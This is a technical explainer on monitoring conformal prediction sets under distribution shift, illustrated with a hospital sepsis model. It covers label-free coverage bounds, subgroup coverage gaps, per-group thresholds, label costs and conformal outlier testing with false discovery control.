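The test tracks the average miss rate since monitoring began, so a long good record delays the alarm when the data drift. After 1,000 patients with a miss rate of 10 percent, a jump to 25 percent takes another 1,000 patients to bring the average up to 17.5 percent. One remedy is to start a new test with every case and stop at the first alarm from any of them. This weakens the guarantee. If each test has a false alarm probability of δ, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/δ cases, so guaranteeing an average wait of at least 1,000 cases requires a δ of 0.001.

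Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried the test on prediction sets for small photographs in ten classes, using artificial fog of three strengths and a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Only the thickest fog consistently set off the alarm. With a target miss rate of 5 percent instead of 10, the sets were larger and the fog reduced coverage less. In a second experiment, they tracked the error rate of a network that classifies handwritten digits. Moving the digits within the image, which hardly affects a human reader, raised the error rate more than changes that look worse. An alarm for any change in the data, such as one based on a conformal test martingale, would not distinguish harmful changes from benign ones.

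### Using a labelled sample to repair the sets

Labels can also help to restore coverage. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, split a small labelled sample of the new data in two. They use one part to train a second model, the audit model, to predict whether the old model's top prediction is right. The audit model can use the inputs as well as the old model's probabilities, so it can learn that the old model fails on, say, images from a particular scanner, even if the old model is confident about them.

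With two labels, the audit model's output gives the new probabilities. If the old model predicts "no sepsis" and the audit model gives that prediction a 60 percent chance of being right, the new probabilities are 0.60 for "no sepsis" and 0.40 for "sepsis". The method then runs ordinary conformal calibration with these probabilities on the other part of the sample. The resulting sets have 90 percent coverage on the new data even if the audit model is poor. A second version keeps the old model's scores and calibrates so that coverage holds both for cases the audit model rates as reliable and for those it rates as unreliable.

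Recalibrating the old model on the new sample would also restore average coverage, but the audit model spreads that coverage more evenly across inputs. In one test, Zhou and colleagues used tissue images with and without tumours, 90 percent from the hospital where the old model was trained and 10 percent from another. With between 200 and 2,000 labels, every method reached 90 percent coverage on average, but with recalibration alone, coverage was well below that on images where the old model was unreliable. The audit versions raised coverage on those images and kept the average set about as small. Retraining the whole model gave larger sets, which differed little in size between hard and easy images.

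Splitting the sample is a serious drawback when labels are few. A hospital that uses half of 200 labels to train the audit model has 100 left for calibration, so its true coverage has a standard deviation of three percentage points. The hospital should also measure the old sets' coverage on the sample before it recalibrates, because coverage under the new threshold won't show whether the old one had failed.

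### Why no method can measure coverage without labels

Suppose the sepsis model has processed 1,000 patients since the last label arrived. It gave 800 of them the set {no sepsis}, 100 the set {sepsis}, and 100 both labels. If 60 of the 800 have sepsis and 40 of the {sepsis} patients do not, the sets miss the true label for 100 patients, and coverage is 90 percent. If a new strain caused sepsis without changing the patients' records, the model would give the same sets, but 300 of the 800 might have sepsis. With the same 40 misses among the {sepsis} patients, there would be 340 misses, and coverage would be 66 percent.

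A label-free method uses only the records, probabilities and prediction sets, which are identical in both worlds, so it gives the same answer in both. If it estimates coverage correctly in the first world, it is wrong by 24 points in the second. If it raises an alarm in the second world, it also raises a false alarm in the first. More unlabeled data or a better statistic cannot help, because the worlds differ only in their labels.

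However, the prediction sets limit the possible coverage even without labels. An empty set never contains the true label, and a set with every label always does. The coverage of a batch therefore lies between the share of full sets and the share of non-empty sets. For the 1,000 sepsis patients, this range is 10 to 100 percent, which is too wide to be useful. But in Eniolade's kidney-disease study, the XGBoost classifier gave 53 percent of the Boston patients an empty set, so a hospital could have known before it had any diagnoses that coverage there was at most 47 percent.

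Coverage can't exceed the average set size, because a set that contains the true label has at least one label. If the average size in a batch is below 0.90, its coverage must be below 90 percent, whatever kind of shift occurred. An average above 0.90 doesn't show whether coverage has reached 90 percent.

Learning more than this without labels requires an assumption that rules out one of the two worlds. One such assumption is covariate shift, under which the relation between records and sepsis stays the same, which rules out the new strain. Other methods assume that the model's probabilities or errors behave predictably under the shift.

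### A bound from the candidate labels

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, estimate how much a shift could have reduced coverage. They define the coverage gap as the absolute difference between coverage on the old and new data, averaged over all target levels from 0 to 100 percent. The gap depends only on the distributions of the true labels' scores before and after the shift. Optimal transport measures the distance between these two distributions as the least movement needed to turn one into the other, and this distance gives an upper bound on the gap.

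Without labels, the new scores of the true labels are unknown. But each true label is one of the candidates, so its score lies between the lowest and the highest candidate score for that input. Let F be the cumulative distribution of the calibration scores, p their density, and F_low and F_high the cumulative distributions of the lowest and highest candidate scores on the new inputs. The bound is then

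$$\text{gap} \le \frac{1}{2}\int p(s)\Big(|F(s)-F_{high}(s)| + |F(s)-F_{low}(s)| + F_{low}(s)-F_{high}(s)\Big)\,ds.$$

This bound holds for any shift, so it has to allow for both sepsis worlds, and it can be very loose. If a model was accurate on the calibration data and is just as confident on the new data, its lowest scores are distributed like the calibration scores and its highest scores are all close to one. The formula then gives a bound of one half, the largest possible gap, which would occur if coverage were zero at every target level. The bound is therefore uninformative for a model that may have become confidently wrong.

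Correia and Louizos obtain a tighter bound by replacing the lowest and highest scores with the scores of two labels, one drawn from the model's probabilities and one drawn at random. In their experiments, the true scores usually lie between these two, but this isn't guaranteed. They mainly use the bound to weight the calibration scores, choosing the weights that minimize it. Because the gap is an average over all target levels, a small gap doesn't ensure that coverage at the 90 percent level is close to 90 percent.

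### Recalibrating on the model's own confidence

An older approach assumes that a model's confidence falls when its prediction sets start to miss the true label. In *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, Yilmaz and Heckel (2022) acknowledge that recalibration without labels is impossible in general, but propose a rule that works on many natural shifts. Sets calibrated for 90 percent coverage on photographs contained the true label for only 64 percent of ImageNet-Sketch drawings with the APS score, and 38 percent with the probability-threshold score.

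The rule uses the model's top probability for each image. Suppose the target miss rate is 10 percent, and 10 percent of the new images have a top probability below 0.30. If only 4 percent of the old images fall below 0.30, the rule recalibrates on the old labelled data with a target miss rate of 4 percent, which gives larger sets. It also makes a similar comparison among the images with the highest top probabilities, and uses the smaller of the two miss rates. This recovered most of the lost coverage on several ImageNet variants and nearly all of it on some.

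Yilmaz and Heckel prove that the rule works, but only for a simple artificial problem with two input features, one of which has a misleading correlation with the label. If a model stays equally confident while getting more answers wrong, both comparisons and the threshold stay the same. A hospital could also use the adjusted miss rate as a warning sign, since a fall from 10 to 4 percent means the model has become less confident.

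Pseudo-calibration relies on the model even more, because it sets the threshold using the model's own predicted labels (pseudo-labels). *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* shows why set size then no longer works as a warning sign. The study's nonconformity score compares a label with its strongest competitor, so with pseudo-labels only the top label can pass the threshold, and every set holds one label or none. Later inputs come from the same shifted distribution as the inputs used to set the threshold, so by the usual rank argument, the share of non-empty sets equals the target coverage on average, however large the shift. With a target of 80 percent, the expected set size is 0.80.

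Coverage can't exceed the model's accuracy, because each set contains at most the model's top prediction. On mildly altered photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, accuracy was 45.93 percent and coverage was 41.83 percent. About seven in ten of the model's wrong answers passed the threshold.

The study also compares four label-free thresholds with one computed from true labels on the new data. The table gives coverage for an 80 percent target, with average set size in brackets. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. The third method replaces the pseudo-labels of uncertain images with random labels, which raises the threshold. The fourth is the entropy scaling of Kasa and colleagues.

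| Images and strength of shift | Old threshold | Pseudo-labels | Partly random pseudo-labels | Entropy scaling | True new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.7 | 72% (0.73) | 78% (0.80) | 90% (0.97) | 99% (2.01) | 80% (0.81) |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 24% (0.41) | 33% (0.80) | 53% (2.27) | 62% (3.11) | 80% (5.52) |
| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75% (4.52) | 42% (0.80) | 93% (15.23) | 95% (17.30) | 80% (5.76) |
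| CIFAR-100, 0.7 | 56% (5.01) | 26% (0.81) | 86% (24.56) | 84% (20.47) | 80% (17.05) |

On MNIST, the old threshold gave average set sizes of 0.73 and 0.41, which are enough to prove without labels that coverage had fallen below 80 percent. Pseudo-calibration raised coverage by six to nine points but moved the average size back to 0.80, so the size no longer proved that coverage was too low. On CIFAR-100, where the model was less accurate, pseudo-calibration did much worse than keeping the old threshold. The two methods that enlarge the sets overshot the coverage target on mild shifts and fell far short of it on the stronger MNIST shift, and an operator without labels could not have told which had happened.

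### Predicting the model's errors

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas by replacing true errors with predicted ones. A second model, trained on labelled data, estimates how large the first model's error will be for each input. These estimates are usually poor, so the method uses them only to separate high-error inputs from the rest. It uses labelled data to choose a cutoff that flags as many high-error inputs as possible while keeping false flags below 20 percent of all flags. In deployment, the monitor tracks the share of flagged inputs, subtracts the share of false flags seen in the labelled data, and raises an alarm if a lower confidence bound on the result exceeds the original rate by more than a tolerance.

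This controls false alarms if the share of false flags in deployment does not rise above its original level. When Amoukou and colleagues checked this assumption on their datasets, it held in about half of the cases, and the excess in the rest was often below one percentage point. The assumption does not prevent missed alarms. For example, the second model receives the same records in both sepsis worlds and predicts the same errors, so the monitor raises no alarm about the new strain.

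The largest test used US census data. For each state, Amoukou and colleagues trained a model on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and to later years. The monitor detected 48 percent of the harmful shifts, and 1.9 percent of its alarms were false. A simpler monitor that averaged the predicted errors detected only 1 percent of the shifts. The experiments tracked prediction errors, but an operator could instead train the second model to predict conformal misses. These results suggest that an alarm is a good reason to collect labels, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the model still works.

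### Early warning on graphs

A label-free signal is more useful if it changes before coverage falls. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, October 2026) tested whether two such signals do this for classifiers of graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. A second neural network estimates how much each edge contributes to the classifier's answer. One signal tracks whether the kinds of edges that mattered during calibration lose importance, and the other tracks how importance is spread across the kinds of edges.

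In the simulations, the classifier can recognise a class by either of two patterns in the graph. If gradual drift weakens one pattern, the classifier relies on the other and keeps answering correctly, but the importance of the edges changes immediately. Coverage falls only when the second pattern also weakens. With both signals together, the median alarm came 8 to 14.5 time steps before coverage fell in four kinds of gradual drift. There was no early warning if both patterns disappeared at the same time, or if the classifier had not learned to use the second pattern well, which was the case for 12 of the 30 trained classifiers.

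When Szandala and Raczkowski added background edges to the graphs, coverage collapsed in all 30 runs, but the main signal never changed enough to raise an alarm. The second signal raised one in 29 of those runs. The entropy of the classifier's predictions never gave early warning at any alarm threshold. On real Bitcoin transactions with an artificial, staged drift, the main signal changed a median of 27 steps before accuracy fell. But when a darknet market closed suddenly in the same data, no label-free signal in the study gave a warning.

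The study also found that coverage can be a misleading measure of harm. If a classifier is almost certain about every calibration case, nearly all its scores are close to zero, and so is the threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, an input whose correct label has a probability of 0.98 gets an empty set, even though the prediction is right. In such cases, harmless changes to the graphs lowered coverage by up to 53 points. By contrast, coverage of the rare class of illicit Bitcoin transactions stayed high but was uninformative, because the threshold was usually at least 0.99 and the sets almost never excluded that class.

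An operator can partly identify the harmless kind of coverage collapse without labels, because its misses are empty sets. If coverage falls and most of the misses are empty sets, the next step is to check the accuracy of the top predictions. A miss from a non-empty set means that the model ruled out the true label and accepted a wrong one.

### The other meaning of coverage

In selective prediction, a model answers only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. "Coverage" there means the share of inputs the model answers, whether or not the answers are right, so an operator can measure it without labels. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv) uses this kind of coverage to detect shift.

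One method uses ten confidence thresholds, chosen on unlabelled data from before deployment. The model answers about 10 percent of inputs at the strictest threshold and progressively more at the others. For each threshold, the method computes a lower bound on the share of inputs the model should answer if the data stay the same. It then measures these shares in each window of new data and raises an alarm if they fall significantly below their bounds. The test included noise, rotation, deliberately misleading images and several other changes to ImageNet photographs. With windows of 50 images, a shifted window received a higher alarm score than an unshifted one about 94 to 95 percent of the time, for three different networks. In one example, the share at the 90 percent threshold was still within its bound, while the share at the 40 percent threshold had fallen the most.

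A fall in this share shows that the model has become less confident, but its answers may or may not be worse. If the model becomes confidently wrong, the share of answered inputs can rise while conformal coverage falls. The two quantities are linked in one case, when a selective model uses the conformal cutoff from the probability-threshold score as its confidence threshold. With that score, a prediction set is non-empty exactly when the top probability reaches the cutoff, so the share of inputs the model answers equals the share of non-empty sets, which is the upper limit on conformal coverage.

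## Can a subgroup lose coverage while the average holds?

Yes. Suppose group A makes up 90 percent of a hospital's patients and group B makes up 10 percent. The sepsis model's prediction sets contain the true label for 93 percent of group A but only 63 percent of group B. Average coverage is then

$$0.90 \times 0.93 + 0.10 \times 0.63 = 0.837 + 0.063 = 0.900,$$

which is exactly the target. Group B's miss rate is 37 percent, nearly four times the rate that the hospital accepted, but a monitor that tracks only the average would see nothing wrong.

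### How gains and losses cancel

A hospital could reach these figures after starting with 90 percent coverage in both groups. If a new strain makes sepsis harder to recognise in group B, coverage there might fall by 27 points. A rise of 3 points in group A would keep the average at 90 percent, because group A is nine times as large.

The average can hold even if group A's coverage doesn't improve. Suppose group A's coverage stays at 93 percent, while group B starts as 20 percent of patients with 78 percent coverage. The average is 90 percent. If group B shrinks to 10 percent of patients and its coverage falls to 63 percent, the average is still 90 percent, because group A now makes up a larger share of patients.

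Changes in set size can cancel in the same way. If group A's cases become clearer, fewer of them get both labels, and their average set might shrink from 1.10 labels to 1.05. If group B's average set grows from 1.20 labels to 1.65, the overall average stays at 1.11. Plotting set size by group would reveal this change without any true labels, unless the model is confidently wrong about group B.

### Image classes that fail under a good average

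Coverage can differ between groups even without a shift. Kasa and Taylor calibrated image classifiers on PlantNet, a collection of plant photographs in which 80 percent of the species account for only 11 percent of the images. Average coverage was 90 percent for every model and score, but between 43 and 74 percent of the species had coverage below 90 percent. Some of these shortfalls are due to chance. The rare species had about four test images each, and a species with true coverage of 90 percent would show at least one miss in four images about a third of the time. But chance can't explain why one model's coverage drops from 90 to 51 percent when every species is weighted equally.

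In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta calibrated three families of image-caption models on ImageNet photographs and tested them on ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings per class. With the APS score, average coverage was about 86 percent, but 10 to 12 percent of classes fell below 70 percent, and the worst had zero coverage. A class with true coverage of 90 percent would almost never fall below 70 percent on 50 drawings. They then applied Conf-OT, a method that uses unlabelled drawings to realign the scores. Average coverage returned to 89 or 90 percent for all three families, but the worst class stayed at zero.

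None of the measurements that Sharma and Dutta took on the original photographs identified the failing classes in advance. A class's coverage on drawings had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the model's accuracy on those drawings, but less than 0.2 with its accuracy, confidence or coverage on photographs. Raising the coverage target did little for the worst classes. With a target of 99.9 percent, one model's worst class reached only 31 percent coverage, and its sets averaged 453 of the 1,000 labels.

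### Gaps between groups of people

There is less evidence on groups of people under shift. You, Ou and Shi (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, studied models that move between hospitals whose records lack different measurements. In one set of patient records, coverage averaged 90 percent but was 82 percent in a subgroup with few missing values. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports that in forecasts for Alzheimer's disease, high coverage of easily predicted patients similarly offsets low coverage of high-risk ones. The pattern recurred in a separate cohort of patients.

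Measured gaps between small groups can be mostly noise. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, predicted Americans' answers to a question about the expected impact of AI and compared coverage across 12 groups defined by race and education. The test data had not shifted, and average coverage was on target. Over 100 random splits of the data, the gap between the best-covered and worst-covered groups averaged 11.5 points, or 13.5 points with survey weights. But sampling error alone would produce a gap of roughly 11 points between the best and worst of twelve groups of these sizes, the smallest of which had only about 32 test cases. When each group's coverage was averaged over all the splits, it ranged from 86.7 percent, for Black college graduates, to 92.3 percent. This 5.6-point gap is better evidence of a real disparity.

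### A separate threshold for each group

Mondrian conformal prediction gives each group its own threshold. The hospital sorts its calibration cases by group and applies the usual rank rule within each one. The groups can also be classes. In that case, "sepsis" enters a set if its score passes the threshold from calibration patients with sepsis, and "no sepsis" enters if its score passes the threshold from patients without it.

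If a new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases in its own group, the usual coverage guarantee holds within that group. The guarantee still holds when the mix of groups changes, because if each group has 90 percent coverage, any mixture of them does too. When the groups are classes, it therefore holds under label shift, since the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

A single threshold can also be adjusted when the mix of groups changes. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) train a second model to estimate which group each new input comes from. In one version, they average these estimates over the new data and choose the threshold that would give 90 percent coverage for that mix. This restores average coverage but can leave coverage unequal across groups.

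Mondrian calibration fails if the shift happens within a group. If a new strain is especially severe in children, a threshold calibrated on last year's children is wrong for this year's. You et al. split a group's coverage gap into an error from sharing one threshold with other groups and an error from a shift within the group. Using a separate threshold for each group removes only the first error.

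The remaining error can be large. *The dashboard says “perfect”*, an audit of network intrusion detection, describes Mondrian sets with a 90 percent target that covered between 15 and 38 percent of cases when the data came from a different year. In one direction of the shift, coverage was 15 percent and 16 percent of the sets held exactly one label. These single-label sets were almost always right and account for all of the coverage, so nearly every other set missed the true label, as empty sets do. The share of sets that don't hold exactly one label rose from about 10 to 84 percent, which an operator could have seen without knowing the true labels.

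Thresholds for small groups are also unstable. When Rafe and Das gave each of the 12 survey groups its own threshold, the average gap grew from 13.5 to 14.7 points. In a group with 45 calibration cases, the average set grew by 0.44 labels, out of five possible. Pulling each group's threshold towards the shared one, more strongly for smaller groups, brought the gap to 13.3 points, which is no real improvement on a single threshold. If the target is 90 percent and a group has fewer than nine calibration cases, its threshold is infinite, so every set contains every label.

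### What it costs to cover every class

When a shift changes the data within classes, setting new thresholds requires new labels. Han, Qu and colleagues calculate how many in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. They first compare two scenarios that differ only in their labels to show what a rule without new labels must give up.

Suppose 5 percent of patients have sepsis with typical records, and another 10 percent have records that look healthy. If all of the healthy-looking patients have sepsis, the prediction sets must include "sepsis" for at least 85 percent of them to cover 90 percent of septic patients. If none of them has sepsis, adding that label is useless. A label-free rule produces the same sets in both scenarios, so it must either add the useless labels or risk covering too few septic patients. Han and colleagues simulated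 180 such pairs of scenarios. The label-free outputs were identical within every pair, and the measured loss of coverage and increase in set size matched the theory to within 0.006.

With labels, the number needed per class grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{K}{\delta},$$

where K is the number of classes, ε is the allowed error in each threshold, and δ is the accepted chance that any class fails. Han and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this order of growth in ε and K. Halving the allowed error quadruples the labels, while adding classes raises the number per class only slowly. For example, take 60 classes and require that, with 95 percent probability, every class has coverage between 90 and 95 percent. By a normal approximation, that takes about 1,200 labels per class, or 72,000 in total. With 600 classes, it would take about 40 percent more per class.

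A weaker requirement is that every threshold is finite and each class has at least 90 percent coverage. For 60 classes and δ = 0.05, this takes 74 labels per class. In a simulation with 345 classes, each class needed 91 labels, or about 31,400 in total. These labels are harder to collect when some classes are rare. When Han and colleagues drew about 31,400 labels at random and the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, 59 percent of the classes got fewer than 91.

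The tests also included real shifts, with a coverage target of 90 percent and the probability-threshold score. The table compares a single threshold for all classes with a separate threshold for each class, all set using the old data. "Weakest tenth" is the average coverage of the worst-covered 10 percent of classes.

| Shift | Classes | Average coverage | Weakest tenth | Worst class | Set size |
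|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new people | 60 | 88% → 88% | 74% → 81% | 70% → 77% | 3.9 → 4.7 |
| Human actions, new sensor | 5 | 50% → 49% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| Small photographs, added noise | 100 | 84% → 82% | 56% → 71% | 39% → 67% | 2.6 → 3.6 |
| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 98% → 97% | 82% → 89% | 19% → 86% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 97% → 95% | 87% → 78% | 46% → 62% | 4.9 → 13.9 |

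In the shift from clip art to photographs, average coverage was eight points above the target, but coverage for one class was 19 percent. Separate thresholds fixed coverage for that class but did not help with the new sensor. On sketches, they nearly tripled the set size and lowered coverage for the weakest tenth.

### Grouping corrupted photographs

In *The Surprising Utility of Group Partitioning in Improving Conformal Prediction*, Thopalli, Narayanaswamy and Thiagarajan (2025) group images by how likely they are under the training distribution instead of by class, and give each of six groups its own threshold. They calibrated and tested a transformer network on equal numbers of original and corrupted ImageNet images. The table gives results for the probability-threshold score, averaged over all corruptions. The coverage gap is how far a group's or class's coverage typically is from 90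 percent.

| Thresholds | Average coverage | Gap across groups | Gap across classes | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all images | 90.1% | 7.3 points | 6.5 points | 10.9 |
| One per class | 90.9% | 6.1 points | 5.1 points | 21.7 |
| One per likelihood group | 91.0% | 1.7 points | 6.1 points | 24.7 |

Likelihood grouping removed most of the gap across groups but barely changed the gap across classes, and it more than doubled the average set size. With APS, sets grew less, from 47 to 56 labels, while the gap across groups fell from 2.7 to 0.5 points. The calibration data already contained corrupted images like those in the test data. The results therefore show that grouping spreads coverage more evenly over a known mix of easy and hard images, but not that old thresholds would maintain coverage under a new kind of corruption.

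### False alarms across many groups

Monitoring each group separately needs far more labels than monitoring the average. A random sample of 200 patients contains about 20 from group B, so the group's measured coverage has a standard error of nearly seven percentage points. With that sample, the hospital could notice a fall to 63 percent but not a fall to 85 percent. It can deliberately label more patients from group B, as long as it gives them less weight when estimating the overall average.

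Monitoring more groups also produces more false alarms. Suppose the hospital monitors 20 groups with 100 labels each. At 90 percent coverage, a group has 10 misses on average and a 4 percent chance of 16 or more. If the hospital raises an alarm at 16 misses and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm among 20 independent groups is 56 percent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted false alarm rate by the number of tests. With 20 groups and an overall rate of 5 percent, each group's rate can be at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The chance of 19 or more misses is 0.0046, which is too high, but the chance of 20 or more is 0.0020, so the alarm threshold rises from 16 misses to 20. The overall false alarm rate is then at most 4 percent, even if the groups overlap.

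The correction makes real failures harder to detect. If coverage in one group falls to 80 percent, the correction lowers the chance of an alarm for that group from 87 to 54 percent. To detect a fall to 85 percent eight times out of ten, the hospital needs about 520 labels per group instead of 250, or 10,400 for all 20 groups. Checking every week requires even more labels.

Reporting the worst group has the same problem. You et al. warn that selecting the worst of many overlapping groups inflates the measured gap. A simulation can show how low the worst group's coverage would fall by chance if every group's true coverage were 90 percent. Sharma and Dutta got their 70 percent floor this way.

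### Groups that nobody defined

A hospital can monitor only the groups it has thought of, and it can't test every combination of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,049 groups, since each attribute can be yes, no or ignored.

Some methods work without group labels. Wang and colleagues give more weight to calibration cases whose internal representations in the model resemble the new input's. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) describes a method that narrowed the coverage gap between skin tones on clinical photographs without using skin-tone labels. Like other label-free methods, these methods miss a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

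With labels, an operator can search for such a group, much as the audit model of Zhou and colleagues learns where an old model fails. One way is to look for a pattern among the cases where the set misses the true label in half of the labelled sample, then test it on the other half. Suppose the misses cluster among patients transferred from one clinic. If the other half contains 30 such patients and the sets miss the true label for 12 of them, when 3 would be expected, the failure is almost certainly real. This is a single test, so it needs no Bonferroni correction. But in a half-sample of 200 patients, a group that makes up 1 percent of the population would contribute only about two, too few to confirm a failure.

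## Can a single input be flagged as out of distribution?

A conformal outlier test can flag a single input as unusual without its label, and it rarely flags normal inputs if the operator sets a strict threshold. It is not guaranteed to catch unusual inputs, and a flag does not mean the model's prediction is wrong.

### Ranking one input against clean data

The outlier test uses a nonconformity score that depends only on the input, whereas the score in earlier sections measured how badly a label fits an input. For example, a hospital could get this score from an anomaly detector trained on the records of ordinary patients. One common detector, the isolation forest, splits the records at random values until each one is alone, and treats a record that separates after few splits as unusual.

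The hospital holds back other ordinary records as a clean calibration set and scores them with the detector. The conformal p-value of a new record is the fraction of records, counting the new one, that score at least as high as it does. If 19 of 999 calibration records score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02. A hospital that flags every record with a p-value of 0.05 or less would flag this one.

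The test does not require diagnoses, but the calibration records must be normal. If they include unusual records, the high scores of those records raise the p-values of later outliers, making the outliers harder to detect.

If the new record is exchangeable with the calibration records, the test flags it with a probability of at most 5 percent. This holds for any detector, though a poor one misses more outliers. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that no theory can guarantee a detection rate without information about what the outliers will look like.

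### What the false alarm rate averages over

Like marginal coverage, the 5 percent false alarm rate is an average over new inputs and calibration sets. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) notes that the rate for a single calibration set varies around this average, with the same Beta distribution as coverage with a fixed threshold.

Stricter levels need more calibration data because the relative spread of the false alarm rate is proportional to 1/√(nα), where n is the number of clean calibration records and α is the level. With 1,600 records, the false alarm rate at a level of 0.10 is almost certainly below 12 percent. At a level of 0.01, it has about a 3 percent chance of being more than 1.5 times the intended rate.

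The guarantee also fails if the normal inputs change, as Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) note in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*. If the hospital takes over a clinic with older patients, an ordinary 85-year-old's record may get a small p-value and be flagged. The flag reflects a real change in the population, but it is a false alarm for anyone looking for abnormal records.

### Testing many inputs at once

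Suppose the hospital screens 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have unusual records, and flags everyone with a p-value of 0.05 or less. It should expect about 48 false alarms from the 950 normal patients, so even if it catches all 50 unusual ones, nearly half of its flags would be false.

Operators who have to investigate each flag therefore often limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false flags among all flags. For m inputs, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this by finding the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k/m times the target rate, then flagging the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

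The simplest proof of this procedure assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values share a calibration set. If that set contains few high scores, every new input looks stranger, which lowers all the p-values. The correlation between the p-values of two normal inputs is only 1/(n + 2), but it affects every pair.

Bates and colleagues prove that if one normal input has a higher p-value, high p-values for the other inputs are at least as probable as before. By an earlier theorem of Benjamini and Yekutieli, the procedure therefore keeps the false discovery rate at or below its target despite this dependence. Bates and colleagues prove that the rate also stays at or below its target with Storey's correction, which estimates the share of normal inputs and loosens the procedure accordingly.

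These results still average over calibration sets. For a hospital with only one calibration set, Bates and colleagues construct calibration-conditional p-values, which are larger than the ordinary ones. With a chosen probability, such as 90 percent, over the draw of the calibration set, flagging inputs whose calibration-conditional p-value is at most t gives a false alarm rate of at most t, for every t at once. With 1,000 calibration points, one version raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046.

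They compared both kinds on seven public datasets, using an isolation forest, a target false discovery rate of 20 percent and test sets with 10 percent outliers. The table shows six of the datasets. The first two columns of results give the false discovery rate that one in ten calibration sets exceeded.

| Data | Unlucky false discovery rate, ordinary | Same, conditional | Outliers found, ordinary | Same, conditional |
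|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle sensor readings | 23% | 20% | 98% | 98% |
| Network intrusions | 23% | 17% | 75% | 68% |
| Credit card fraud | 23% | 20% | 68% | 61% |
| Handwritten digits | 27% | 17% | 42% | 10% |
| Mammography | 29% | 17% | 18% | 6% |
| Forest cover | 30% | 15% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

On the seventh dataset, neither kind of p-value detected any outliers. The average false discovery rate with ordinary p-values was about 20 percent or less on every dataset, as the theory predicts. The stronger guarantee loses few detections when the detector separates outliers well, but most of them when it does not.

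### The smallest possible p-value

A conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), however strange the input is. With 999 calibration points, the minimum is 0.001. If the hospital tests 1,000 inputs with a target false discovery rate of 10 percent, the procedure compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.0001, so a p-value of 0.001 passes only if k is at least 10. The procedure therefore flags either no inputs or at least ten. Ten inputs at 0.001 are enough, and so are twenty at 0.002 or below.

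A single corrupted record among 1,000 patients would therefore go unflagged, even if its score were a thousand times larger than any in the calibration set. The limit makes sense because about one normal patient in 1,000 gets a p-value of 0.001 by chance. With the calibration-conditional version, whose smallest possible p-value is about 0.0046, the minimum number of flags rises to 46.

The hospital can flag one input alone only if n + 1 is at least m divided by the target rate, which here requires at least 9,999 calibration points. It could instead test the patients in 20 batches of 50, and the smallest p-value in each batch would then be compared with 0.002. But each batch with no outliers has a 10 percent chance of a false flag, so if there are no outliers at all, the hospital should expect false flags in about two of the 20 batches.

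Hennhöfer and colleagues describe methods that train several detectors on overlapping parts of the data, so that every clean record also serves for calibration. These methods give finer p-values, but their guarantees are weaker than those from separate training and calibration sets. Smoothing the calibration scores into a continuous curve allows p-values of any size but loses the finite-sample guarantee.

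### Choosing the cutoff after seeing the results

The false discovery rate is an expected value, so the share of false flags in one batch can be much higher. The guarantee also requires the operator to fix the target in advance. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, simulated an analyst who starts with a target of 5 percent and raises it in steps until the procedure selects enough cases. The true share of false selections exceeded the final target.

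Their alternative uses the fact that the joint distribution of normal inputs' p-values depends only on ranks, so a computer can simulate it without any information about the data. For each simulated batch, the computer records the share of p-values at or below t, for every t between 0 and 1. It then finds an upper curve that 90 percent of the simulated batches stay under at every t. Suppose that, under this curve, at most 80 in 1,000 normal inputs have a p-value of 0.05 or less. If the hospital finds 160 inputs with p-values that low, it can be 90 percent confident that at most half of them are false flags and, at once, that the corresponding bounds hold at all other cutoffs.

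In a simulation with 1,000 calibration points and 1,000 test inputs, the bound held at all cutoffs in 96 of 100 runs, against a target of 90. Because it must cover all cutoffs at once, the bound is looser at any single cutoff.

### From single flags to a drift signal

A single small p-value may come from one unusual patient, but a batch with too many small p-values suggests that the population has changed. If nothing has changed, about 5 percent of p-values should be at or below 0.05. The standard error of this share, like that of measured coverage, includes noise from both the batch and the calibration set.

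With 500 new patients and 999 calibration records, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points, so a share of 9 percent would be more than three standard errors above the nominal 5 percent. Larger batches can't reduce the standard error below 0.7 points, because the calibration set contributes that much on its own. The first few batches are therefore a safer baseline than 5 percent.

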